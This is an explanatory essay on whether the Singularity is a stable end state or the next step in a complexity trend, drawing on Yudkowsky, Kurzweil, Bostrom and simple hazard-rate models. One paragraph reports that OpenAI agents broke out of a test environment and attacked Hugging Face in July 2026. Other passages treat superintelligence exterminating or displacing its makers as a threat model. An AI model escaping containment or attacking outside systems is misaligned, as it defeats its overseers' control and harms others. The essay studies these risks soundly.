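# Is the Singularity a stable end state or the next step in a cosmic trend, and must intelligent species build successors?

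## What are the stable-state and complexity-trend arguments?

The Singularity is the hypothetical creation of minds well beyond human intelligence, together with the break in history that many people expect to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this meaning in the 1980s. Most arguments about it concern how fast computers improve and whether they could improve themselves. Two broader arguments hardly depend on computers. The stable-state argument is that an intelligent species with powerful technology cannot stay as it is, and will either die out or make something more intelligent than itself. The complexity-trend argument is that the universe has produced ever more complex things at an increasing pace since the Big Bang, and the Singularity is the next step. Writers often treat the two as one argument, but they rest on different evidence, and either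 could be right while the other is wrong.

### An exchange in 1999

In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead asked the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, whether the Singularity was inevitable or contingent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) that it was "absolutely contingent." If grey goo (a runaway swarm of self-copying nanomachines) ate the planet, there would be no Singularity. But if anyone survived, he expected that either the Singularity would eventually occur or someone would sooner or later blow up the planet, and he wrote that there were "no realistic stable states except those two."

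A stable state here is a condition that a species never leaves once it enters. Probability theorists call such a condition absorbing. Extinction is the obvious example. Humanity today is in a middle state, technological and intelligent but neither extinct nor surpassed. Yudkowsky claims that no species stays in this middle state. How humanity will leave it is still open, which is why he could call the Singularity contingent while also saying that it "will eventually occur" if people survive.

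Burkhead wanted to know why he should spend time and money on the Singularity if it was going to happen anyway. Dan Clemmensen (1999) replied in the same thread that the Singularity was inevitable but its timing was not, and that humanity was probably in a race between the Singularity and some cataclysm such as a war, a plague or a comet. These claims conflict, because a Singularity on Earth is not inevitable if a cataclysm could come first. Yudkowsky's version is more careful and answers Burkhead better, since effort can matter a great deal when there are two possible endings.

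Another subscriber, who signed as Dan, called a Singularity "totally inevitable" as long as it could come from a species other than ours. Jason Spencer (1999) replied that he agreed for the universe as a whole but doubted it for Earth. Dan was assuming that intelligence arises more than once.

### The reasons for expecting two endings

Yudkowsky gave his reasons at greater length in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. If humanity survives the next thousand years, he argued, someone will start tinkering with brains or build an AI, whatever safeguards exist. But a young technological species can also destroy itself in many ways, and he thought nanotechnological war was the most likely. He concluded that someone will eventually make "either a superweapon or a superintelligence". A superintelligence is a mind, or system of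 minds, far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He also argued that natural selection would produce superintelligence by itself in a million years, and that the universe will become unliveable in a few hundred billion years unless some intelligence intervenes.

The last of these reasons is close to a truism, because a middle state that lasted a hundred billion years would be stable enough for any practical purpose. He offered no evidence for the claim about natural selection. The argument depends almost entirely on the thousand-year claim, which is about what people do when a technology is both tempting and dangerous.

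He also argued from the lack of any sign of aliens. If an earlier species had carried on forever with minds like ours, he reasoned, it would have filled the universe, including Earth. But in the same passage he admitted that he could think of no life cycle for an intelligent species, "from an absolute Transcendence to a complete fizzle", that fits what astronomers see. This weakens his argument, because if the lack of aliens is evidence against species that keep minds like ours, it is also evidence against species that build superintelligences, which one might expect to be at least as visible.

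The British statistician I. J. Good had already made a similar argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Human beings could die out in either of Yudkowsky's two stable states. In the *Principles* he hoped for endless growth for every human being, but he also considered a "Shiva-Singularity" in which superintelligence exterminates humanity. The two states differ in whether a greater-than-human mind exists afterwards. An intelligence that a species makes is its successor if it surpasses the species and takes over its leading role, whether or not the species survives.

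### The long acceleration

The trend argument has older roots. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technological change, based on the rate at which coal output doubled. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such forecasts, treats his as an early example. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and paleontologist, extended the acceleration to the whole history of the cosmos.

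*Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) describes Teilhard's theory of rising complexity. Teilhard called a thing complex if it has many elements, tightly organised and linked to one another in varied ways. Complexity in this sense increases in steps: stars build atoms, planets build large molecules and then cells, and living things build brains. Teilhard thought consciousness rises with complexity at each step. In his view, radio, television and computers are now joining humanity into a single thinking layer around the Earth, the noosphere, and the process ends at the Omega Point. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, a chapter of *The Future of Man*, he wrote of humanity reaching a "higher critical point" of instability and metamorphosis. He identified this with the second coming of Christ, which is not what most engineers mean by the Singularity.

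Teilhard was sure that the rise in complexity would not stop halfway. He listed ways humanity might end, including microbes, sterility and war, and concluded from the past course of evolution that these premature disasters would not happen. Yudkowsky, by contrast, treats extinction as one of only two possible end states for humanity. Steinhart, a sympathetic reader who recasts Teilhard's "consciousness" as computing power, rejects Teilhard's certainty. He writes that the most anyone can argue for is some degree of probability that humanity, or some civilisation somewhere, reaches the later stages.

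Like Teilhard, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil describes an ascent, but in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he attributes it to feedback rather than a special "radial energy". Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools for building the next, so each stage goes faster. Cells took billions of years to evolve, the major animal groups of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Technology then became the faster process, and Kurzweil counts it as a continuation of biological evolution. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, but a new one replaces it and the overall growth continues. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

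He put numbers on this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The sum is easy to reconstruct. Count the first decade at twice the starting rate, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times:

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years.

(Continuous doubling gives about 14,800 years, but the difference hardly matters for a claim of this kind.) Half of the total falls in the century's last decade, so the figure is much more a prediction that the doubling will continue than a summary of the past. If the doubling stops in 2050, the same method gives about 620 years of progress by then.

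Kurzweil qualifies his argument in two ways. He says growth never becomes infinite and only looks vertical to unenhanced humans, so "Singularity" is a metaphor for him. He also distinguishes the rising quantity, which he calls "order" in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), from complexity. Order is how well information fits a purpose, and a simpler design can have more of it than a complicated one. He thinks more order generally brings more complexity, but that is a separate claim, and one can accept either without the other.

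### Three meanings of one word

These arguments are hard to compare partly because "Singularity" has meant at least three things. Yudkowsky separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's sense of "Singularity". Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. The strong version adds that this change follows smooth curves and that forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given machine will arrive.

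The *event horizon* view comes from Vinge. In a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and said the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a mind's choices takes a mind at least as smart.

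Good's *intelligence explosion* argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In the strong version, the process sustains itself only if, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies away. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

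Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies both that the future is unpredictable and that progress will jump to a new speed. Others had been complaining for years, including the economist Robin Hanson, who objected in a 1998 discussion on the Extropians list that many people foresaw some big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

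People were still using the word "singularity" in different senses in July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk had written much the same, days after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agents had not set their own goals and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman expects a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, while Jackson was looking for a loss of control, so they could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

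Yudkowsky's 1999 argument is about the creation of greater minds and does not depend on any of the strong claims. It would work just as well if superintelligence arrived slowly and behaved predictably. The strong event-horizon claim would undermine it, because that claim rules out knowing anything about the world after the Singularity, including whether it is stable. The trend argument belongs to accelerating change, and predicting a date from it requires the strong version of accelerating change.

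### What each argument needs

| | Stable-state argument | Complexity-trend argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Humanity ends up extinct or surpassed | The Singularity is the next step in a series as old as the universe |
| Main premise | The middle state keeps leaking towards both endings, and neither ending leaks back | Complexity, or order, has risen ever faster, from a cause still at work |
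| Past trend | Not needed | Indispensable |
| Date | None | Around 2045, for Kurzweil |
| Expected path | Any, including a long wait and a sudden exit | A smooth, steepening curve |
| Extinction | One of the two endings | Left to one side, or ruled out (Teilhard) |
| What would sink it | A third condition that lasts | Proof that the curve is an artefact of how people pick and date events |

Vinge offers a candidate for the third condition. He wrote in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that outlawing it merely ensures someone else gets there first. But he took seriously the possibility that it can't happen. Software might prove too hard to design, in which case hardware would level off and people would look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress. In the 1998 discussion he ranked this outcome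 second in likelihood, behind a very rapid takeoff. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because the plateau would have to be safe as well as permanent, and a civilisation that has stopped progressing still has its weapons.

Two further claims usually accompany these arguments. The first is that evolution keeps producing intelligence, given enough planets or time. Dan assumed this in 1999, and Teilhard asserted it when he wrote that every life-bearing planet would acquire its own thinking layer. The second is that a lone intelligent species will build other minds. Yudkowsky called the making of a greater intelligence "a natural stage in the life cycle of any intelligent species".

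The stable-state argument could be true of humanity even if no other intelligent species ever arises. It doesn't strictly need the claim about building successors either, since a species that always refused to build them might eventually die out. But without that claim, the argument is little more than a prediction of extinction. Intelligence arising more than once matters to someone who, like Dan, wants a Singularity to happen somewhere even if humans destroy themselves first. For the trend argument, it is closer to a test, because if a general tendency of matter produces minds, one would expect to find them in more than one place.

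A person can accept the stable-state argument and reject the trend. Even if complexity has no overall direction, Kurzweil's curve comes from the way he chose his events, and human intelligence was a fluke, nuclear weapons are no safer and AI is no harder to build. With any fixed yearly chance of leaving the middle state, however small, humanity will almost certainly leave it eventually, even without acceleration. A person can also believe in the long acceleration and deny that it leads to a stable state. Kurzweil calls the Singularity "the next step in evolution" and expects the minds that come out of it to go on redesigning themselves ever faster. On his account, humanity leaves the middle state for good, but the condition it enters keeps changing.

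## Are extinction and superintelligence the only stable states?

Yudkowsky's claim that extinction and superintelligence are the only stable states depends on how the yearly chances of leaving the state between them change over a very long time. A small model makes it easier to see the claim's assumptions and where they could be wrong.

### A model with three states

Suppose humanity is always in one of three states: middle, extinct or surpassed. Each year that it is in the middle state, it has a chance *d* of destroying itself and a chance *s* of building a successor, which are called hazard rates. In the simplest version, these rates never change, and humanity never leaves the extinct or surpassed state.

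The chance of still being in the middle state after *t* years is then e^(−(s+d)t), and the average time spent there is 1/(s+d) years. The chance that the successor comes before self-destruction is its share of the total hazard, s/(s+d).

If *d* is 0.1% and *s* is 1%, the successor comes first 91% of the time and the average wait is 91 years. If people cut *s* to 0.1% and do nothing about *d*, the average wait rises to 500 years, but the chance of self-destruction before a successor exists rises from 9% to 50%. This is a weaker argument against delay than it appears, because the 91% is only the chance that a successor exists, and a successor might exterminate its makers.

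Nobody knows the real rates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, which works out to a steady *d* of about 0.07% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, or roughly 0.7% a year. Bostrom warns that such figures may be too high, because scholars who think the danger is small are less likely to write books about it. For *s*, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three, which means at least 4% a year.

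| Self-destruction (*d*) | Successor (*s*) | Successor comes first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 91 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 500 years |
| 0.07% | 4% | 98% | 25 years |
| 0.7% | 4% | 85% | 21 years |

The first two rows use round numbers, and the last two combine Forethought's figure with Leslie's and Rees's. The last two rows probably understate the wait, because an intelligence explosion would start before a successor took over.

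### When the middle state can last

If the rates are constant, humanity is certain to leave its current state eventually, but the rates could change. The chance of never leaving is e raised to minus the total hazard over all future years, so humanity has some chance of staying forever if that total is finite and none if it is infinite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula only to human-made extinction, but it works just as well for *s* and *d* together.

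Suppose the combined hazard of extinction and superintelligence is 0.5% a year today and halves every century. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.005 × 100 / ln 2, or about 0.72, and e^(−0.72) is about 0.49. Humanity would have about a 49% chance of never reaching either state, so remaining in the middle state is a possible third outcome.

The risk has to fall fast, though. Sandberg and Armstrong show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012) that a risk shrinking in proportion to 1/t^α has a finite total only if α is greater than one. A hazard could also start at 0.5% a year but fall to half that after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three. It would keep falling towards zero, but the chance of still being in the middle state would be about 10% after ten thousand years and 1% after a million.

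"Never" also needs a qualification. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in 870,000 a year. If the true risk is near that limit, even a species with no dangerous technology would last only about a million years. The Earth will stay habitable for much longer, from a few hundred million to a few billion years, according to *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019).

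Humanity's long survival without building anything cleverer than itself is weak evidence that a technological species can stay in that state. Baum and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that the human lineage has had roughly its present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time nobody could have deliberately caused human extinction or built a cleverer successor. That record helps us estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but the record relevant to *d* and *s* starts with nuclear weapons, which are 81 years old. At the 1.1% combined annual hazard in the table's first row, a species would go 81 years without either outcome about 41% of the time, so our having done so is hardly evidence against that hazard.

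### Ways for the danger to fall

Colonies might let a civilisation last indefinitely. If each has a chance μ of dying in a given period, independently of the others, the chance that all N die in that period is only μ^N. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of colonies need grow only with the logarithm of time for the civilisation to have a positive chance of lasting forever. If each colony has a 10% chance of dying per century, for example, about ten colonies after a million centuries can be enough, provided the civilisation replaces any it loses and keeps adding more at this slow rate. Sandberg reaches a similar result in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* for populations that grow exponentially. Disasters wipe out some of them early, but many others grow too large to be likely to die out.

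This protection depends on colonies failing independently, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that strike every copy at once to dominate in practice. Colonies also raise *s*. Extinction requires every colony to fail, whereas a successor requires only one colony to build a superintelligence, so ten independent colonies are much harder to wipe out than one but more likely to produce a successor.

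Growing wealth may also lower the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the hazard rises with the level of technology, but society can reduce it by giving up some consumption. Poor societies accept risky technologies because they badly need what those technologies produce. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. If that effect is strong enough, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls fast enough for the total hazard over all time to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after older models in which pollution rises and then falls with economic growth.

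This shows that a safe future is possible for a society that chooses its policy well, but not that ours is on such a path. The philosopher David Thorstad complained in 2022 that people had mostly asserted, without much defence, that a brief "time of perils" would be followed by safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede the point about the earlier literature. Their answer assumes a planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone, but actual governments compete, and each bears only part of the risk it creates.

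They argue that if technology is frozen at any level that carries some danger, the yearly hazard never reaches zero, so the total hazard over time is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

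But their model has no surpassed state, and adding one changes the conclusion. Growth makes people rich enough to buy safety, but it also gives them the means to build a successor. Freezing technology holds *s* down but leaves *d* unchanged. To stay in the middle state permanently, a species has to lower both at once, and the obvious ways of lowering one tend to raise the other or leave it unchanged.

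A pause in which research continues might be an exception. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI and separates *state hazard*, the danger of running systems at a given level of capability, from *step hazard*, the danger of jumping to the next level. A pause stops the step hazard. The state hazard continues but falls with safety research, and in the model one year of that research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 0.36 of what it would have been. If research kept reducing the hazard at that rate, the hazard would fall exponentially and its total over all time would be finite. But the model covers a short period of rapid AI progress, and it would be rash to assume the same rate of learning for centuries.

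### Collapse and plateau

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity doesn't require being surpassed, because Bostrom counts any radical change in the human condition, such as an enormous population or very long lives. People who lived for a thousand years and never built a superintelligence could be posthuman and still be in the middle state between extinction and superintelligence. So even if Bostrom is right that humanity will either die out or become posthuman, that doesn't mean it will be surpassed.

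In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers without end. Bostrom thinks this would require a strangely precise mechanism, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill the species. Each cycle also has some chance of ending in extinction or breaking through to something new. As with yearly hazard rates, the pattern will eventually break unless that chance shrinks quickly enough from one cycle to the next.

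He also finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but from which they can never rebuild. Baum and colleagues find this much easier to imagine. They expect survivors to recover farming in most cases, since seeds, livestock and books would outlast the disaster. They are less confident about industry, which arose only once, in Britain, even though China, India, Greece and Rome had all built sophisticated farming societies. The cheapest coal, oil and metal ores are gone, but rivers could still provide power and ruined cities would be full of refined metal. They tentatively give industry about an even chance of returning once lost.

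If they are right, the three-state model is missing a state. A farming species stranded without industry could neither blow itself up nor build a successor, and it might last far longer than an industrial one, though it would still die out eventually. RWallace describes such a world in *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the story, a librarian in the year 3009 tries to find out why the age of flying machines ended and dies without learning the answer. Much later, the warming Sun kills off the species. For Yudkowsky's purposes this is slow extinction, but for anyone planning on a scale of ten thousand years it is a third stable state.

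A plateau is a civilisation that keeps its technology and stops advancing. *Making AI Inevitable* includes stagnation, cycles and roughly linear growth among the alternatives to continued exponential progress. Linear growth does the middle state little good, because a slow line still arrives if superintelligence lies somewhere along it. Only a real halt would help, and Bostrom considers three causes for one:

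- **Physics forbids going further.** He sees no sign of this, since known laws appear to permit posthuman technologies.
- **The work is too hard.** A long series of manageable steps would only take time. The difficulty would have to lie in huge systems that nobody could build by trial and error, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
- **People decide to stop.** Enough of them would have to want to, every country and underground group would have to comply, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years.

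In the last of these cases, if rulers enforced the decision with mind control or total surveillance, their methods might change human life so much that the result no longer counted as human. Bostrom still considers the plateau more likely to last than recurrent collapse, because a static political system could in principle prevent further change.

Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about "status quo trajectories", in which civilisation continues in roughly its present form. They think it will probably "either die out or transform", citing past mass extinctions, the speed of current change and earlier transformations such as farming and industry. They acknowledge that they may be underestimating how durable the present form of civilisation is. They argue from plausibility and don't estimate hazard rates, and their argument is much stronger over a billion years than over a thousand.

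### Does the danger fall by itself?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known reason to think that *d* will not fall on its own. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

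Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but the method would leak, or somebody abroad would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Extortionists and nihilists would destroy many cities before any ban took hold. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nobody knew that in advance, and Bostrom attributes our survival to luck.

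The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

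The hypothesis gives the stable-state argument only limited support, for two reasons. First, Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could suffer several such collapses without going extinct. Yudkowsky would need a stronger version about existential catastrophe, which Bostrom mentions but sets aside. Second, Bostrom says that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed", because better policing and global governance could stabilise the world. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

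The critics mostly attack the urn model. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another LessWrong post, points out that some inventions protect against others. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could blunt an engineered plague without a police state. If every black ball has a countermeasure, drawing many balls at once makes the countermeasure more likely to arrive before the danger or together with it, and drawing faster shortens any gap between them. The post adds that clumsy bans can backfire. A worldwide ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop law-abiding companies that want to fuel power stations but do much less to stop North Korea.

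The argument depends almost entirely on whether antidotes exist. The post treats this as nearly certain because few inventions have been disastrous so far, but past inventions are a poor sample of future ones. Bostrom already allows that vulnerabilities can close, and doubts that anyone will find a technical protection against nuclear weapons. Even if someone invents an antidote, it still has to reach eight billion people. These objections don't undermine the point about bans, which gives a good reason to doubt that a regulator could reliably identify the black balls.

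In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks people could get better at identifying dangerous technologies, which Bostrom compares to black balls drawn from an urn. Bostrom treats invention as mostly random, whereas Ćirković argues that technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers can chart. They wouldn't need to chart every technology, only to know which groups tend to be dangerous. Such a map would help people avoid developing the dangerous ones, but it would also reveal them to everyone else. Bostrom's physicist who discovers an easy way to build a nuclear bomb faces the same problem, since he can't warn his colleagues without telling them what to look for.

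In his other objection, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule produces many people who want to destroy civilisation, so worldwide surveillance might create the threat it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence of how many such people a regime creates. But if he is even partly right, the surveillance Bostrom describes would both lower and raise *d*, and nobody can say by how much.

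### A world order that stops the clock

A singleton might reduce both hazards. It is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone enforces as possible singletons. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, and that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to prevent internal challenges.

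A singleton controlled by humans could outlaw both superweapons and superintelligence, and it would have no rivals. This is the strongest candidate for a third stable state, and Yudkowsky must show that it would fail.

A global regime that banned dangerous technology would have to enforce the ban everywhere, and a single lapse might be enough to defeat it. A regime with a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year would last a thousand years on average, and then the old hazards would return. A thousand years is short for a stable state, so the regime's own chance of collapse would have to fall quickly too. Bostrom also warns that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, with no healthy neighbour to copy or flee to. RWallace makes the same point with fifteenth-century China, which gave up its ocean-going fleets for political reasons while a divided Europe kept exploring. A regime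 that froze its technology also could not develop new defences against a warming Sun.

A superintelligent singleton would avoid most of these problems, but it would already count as the superintelligence state. A third stable state would therefore have to be a world government that is extremely competent, extremely durable and run by ordinary human minds. Nobody has shown that such a government is impossible or given much reason to expect one.

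### Is superintelligence itself stable?

So far the model has had no exit from the surpassed state. But Bostrom writes that while a humanity that goes extinct stays extinct, a posthuman civilisation might revert to a human condition. It might also destroy itself. If the surpassed state has its own hazard rate, and that hazard adds up to infinity over time, then extinction is the only stable state and superintelligence is just another middle state.

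Yudkowsky's claim that the surpassed state is stable would still hold if the superintelligence in charge changed. If one superintelligence overthrows another, or builds a third that replaces them both, a greater-than-human mind is still in charge.

A separate dispute is whether the details of a civilisation's future also settle down. In his 1997 email post *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom suggested that the futures of civilisations like ours follow a small number of paths. He reasoned that more powerful agents can better reshape the world to suit their desires, and can reshape the desires too. If influential agents hold only a few ultimate goals, civilisation should end up in one of a few conditions, such as maximum pleasure, maximum reproduction or annihilation. He offered this as a sketch of an argument that would need a book.

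More recently, Forethought has argued that advanced AI would bring, in quick succession, several new ways to make arrangements last. For example, the first division of star systems among powerful groups would strongly shape every later one. Other writers have claimed that societies with advanced AI could stay stable for billions of years. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists that claim among the weakest parts of the blog's own case and describes the blog's treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

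There are also reasons to doubt that superintelligence is stable. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways of surviving for ever, being many and being smart. Natural selection relies on numbers, but a single subject such as a civilisation has to rely on intelligence. That is difficult when the survivor can modify itself, because one bad change could undo every earlier precaution. Several rival superintelligences would be safer in numbers, but they could have arms races, which Bostrom counts among the problems that may need a singleton to solve.

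Growth might increase the danger instead of reducing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model of a world run by transformative AI in which the yearly extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth in consumption then raises the hazard by a fixed amount each year. If that amount were a thousandth of a percentage point, a world that began with no extinction hazard would have an even chance of extinction by about year 372. The model concerns human extinction, but the same arithmetic would apply to a successor whose own technology endangered it.

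Bostrom gives three reasons why the risk might drop sharply once a civilisation gets through the next few centuries. Superintelligent planners would foresee dangers better, colonies would spread the risk, and most of the dangerous inventions would already have arrived. Colonies would protect ordinary humans in much the same way, so they give little reason to think the surpassed state is safer than the middle one. Better foresight is the main reason to expect a successor's risk to fall faster than ours, and it is plausible but untested.

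Even a very careful successor will eventually face physical limits, though not soon. Baum and colleagues cite estimates that the stars will stop shining in about 10^14 years and that proton decay will end matter in its present form in about 10^36 years.

### Is extinction final?

For humanity, extinction is about as final as anything can be, but *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon*, an article that David Denkenberger co-wrote, proposes storing data on the Moon in the hope that the next civilisation on Earth will bring humans back to life. The plan requires a limited form of the recurrence claim, that at least one more civilisation will arise on Earth.

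If intelligence can evolve again, the model needs a transition from extinction back to the middle state. Extinction would then be permanent for each species but not for the planet. If the planet lasted forever and superintelligence were permanent once reached, some species would eventually build a successor, and superintelligence would be the only stable state.

Earth won't stay habitable forever, so it matters how quickly a new technological species appears after the last one dies. Suppose each technological species has a 50% chance of building a superintelligence before it destroys itself, and Earth stays habitable for another 600 million years. If a new one takes 300 million years on average to appear, the chance that something from Earth eventually builds a superintelligence rises from 50% to about 82%. If it takes six billion years on average, the chance rises only to about 52%. These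 numbers are illustrations, and the fossil record is the place to look for better ones.

The same reasoning is much stronger when applied to a whole universe. If a million species reach the middle state independently and each has even a 1% chance of building a successor, about ten thousand of them will do so. Dan's 1999 phrase "totally inevitable" would then be fair, provided it included Jason Spencer's reservation about Earth. But the lack of any sign of aliens, already a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, counts against this picture too. Either fewer species reach the middle state, or each is less likely to build a successor, or successors are hard to see.

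## Why would every intelligent species build a successor?

If technological species are common, it matters a great deal how likely each of them is to build a successor. Several writers put the chance close to certainty, and some of them mean every such species, not just ours. Their reasons overlap, and together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Minds more capable than the species' own are possible.
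2. The species can learn to make them.
3. Each small step towards them pays whoever takes it.
4. Nobody can stop everybody else from taking those steps.
5. The resulting minds displace their makers.

All five have to hold. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only 59% likely, even for a single species.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error), comes closest to stating the whole argument. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable and argued for it in four steps: no government or organisation has a dominant, unified view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things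 around will gain resources and power. He didn't argue that AI benefits those who build it, presumably because he took that for granted.

### Minds above the species' own level are possible

The safest premise, at least in the human case, is that something could surpass the human brain. Even the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who reject much of what Sutton concludes, accept it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They think it would be foolish to deny, since the brain is a product of evolution with tight limits on its speed, memory and computing power.

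The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols and so understands nothing, however well it performs. Even if he is right, a machine that understands nothing could design better machines or win wars. His argument matters much more for whether such a machine would be a good successor.

The premise that a species can build something smarter than itself is less certain for other species than for humans. A species whose brains evolution constrained less than ours, or that had already rebuilt its own brains, might be near the physical limit on intelligence, though nobody knows where that limit is.

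### The species can learn to make them

The roboticist Moravec (1994) predicted in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that machines would reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion calculations a second. He estimated that the whole brain would need ten thousand times as much, roughly the power of a million personal computers of the day. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take about forty.

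Moravec expected general-purpose robots in factories and some homes by 2010, with reasoning arriving last, but reasoning came much sooner than capable household robots. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Moravec had more reason than most to expect this, since he had pointed out that the programs of the 1960s could reason about as well as college freshmen while robots took hours to pick up a few blocks.

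For humans, this premise becomes less doubtful every year. For other species, it depends on Sutton's word "eventually", which is justified only if they do science, keep doing it, and are not killed off first. Even industry is not guaranteed, since it arose only once on Earth.

### Each small step pays

A successor can appear without anyone wanting one. The English novelist Samuel Butler made this point in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a half-joking letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, referring to machines such as steam engines and watches. He argued that people keep the useful designs and drop the rest, so usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He also thought people would help machines to reproduce, because doing so was in people's interest.

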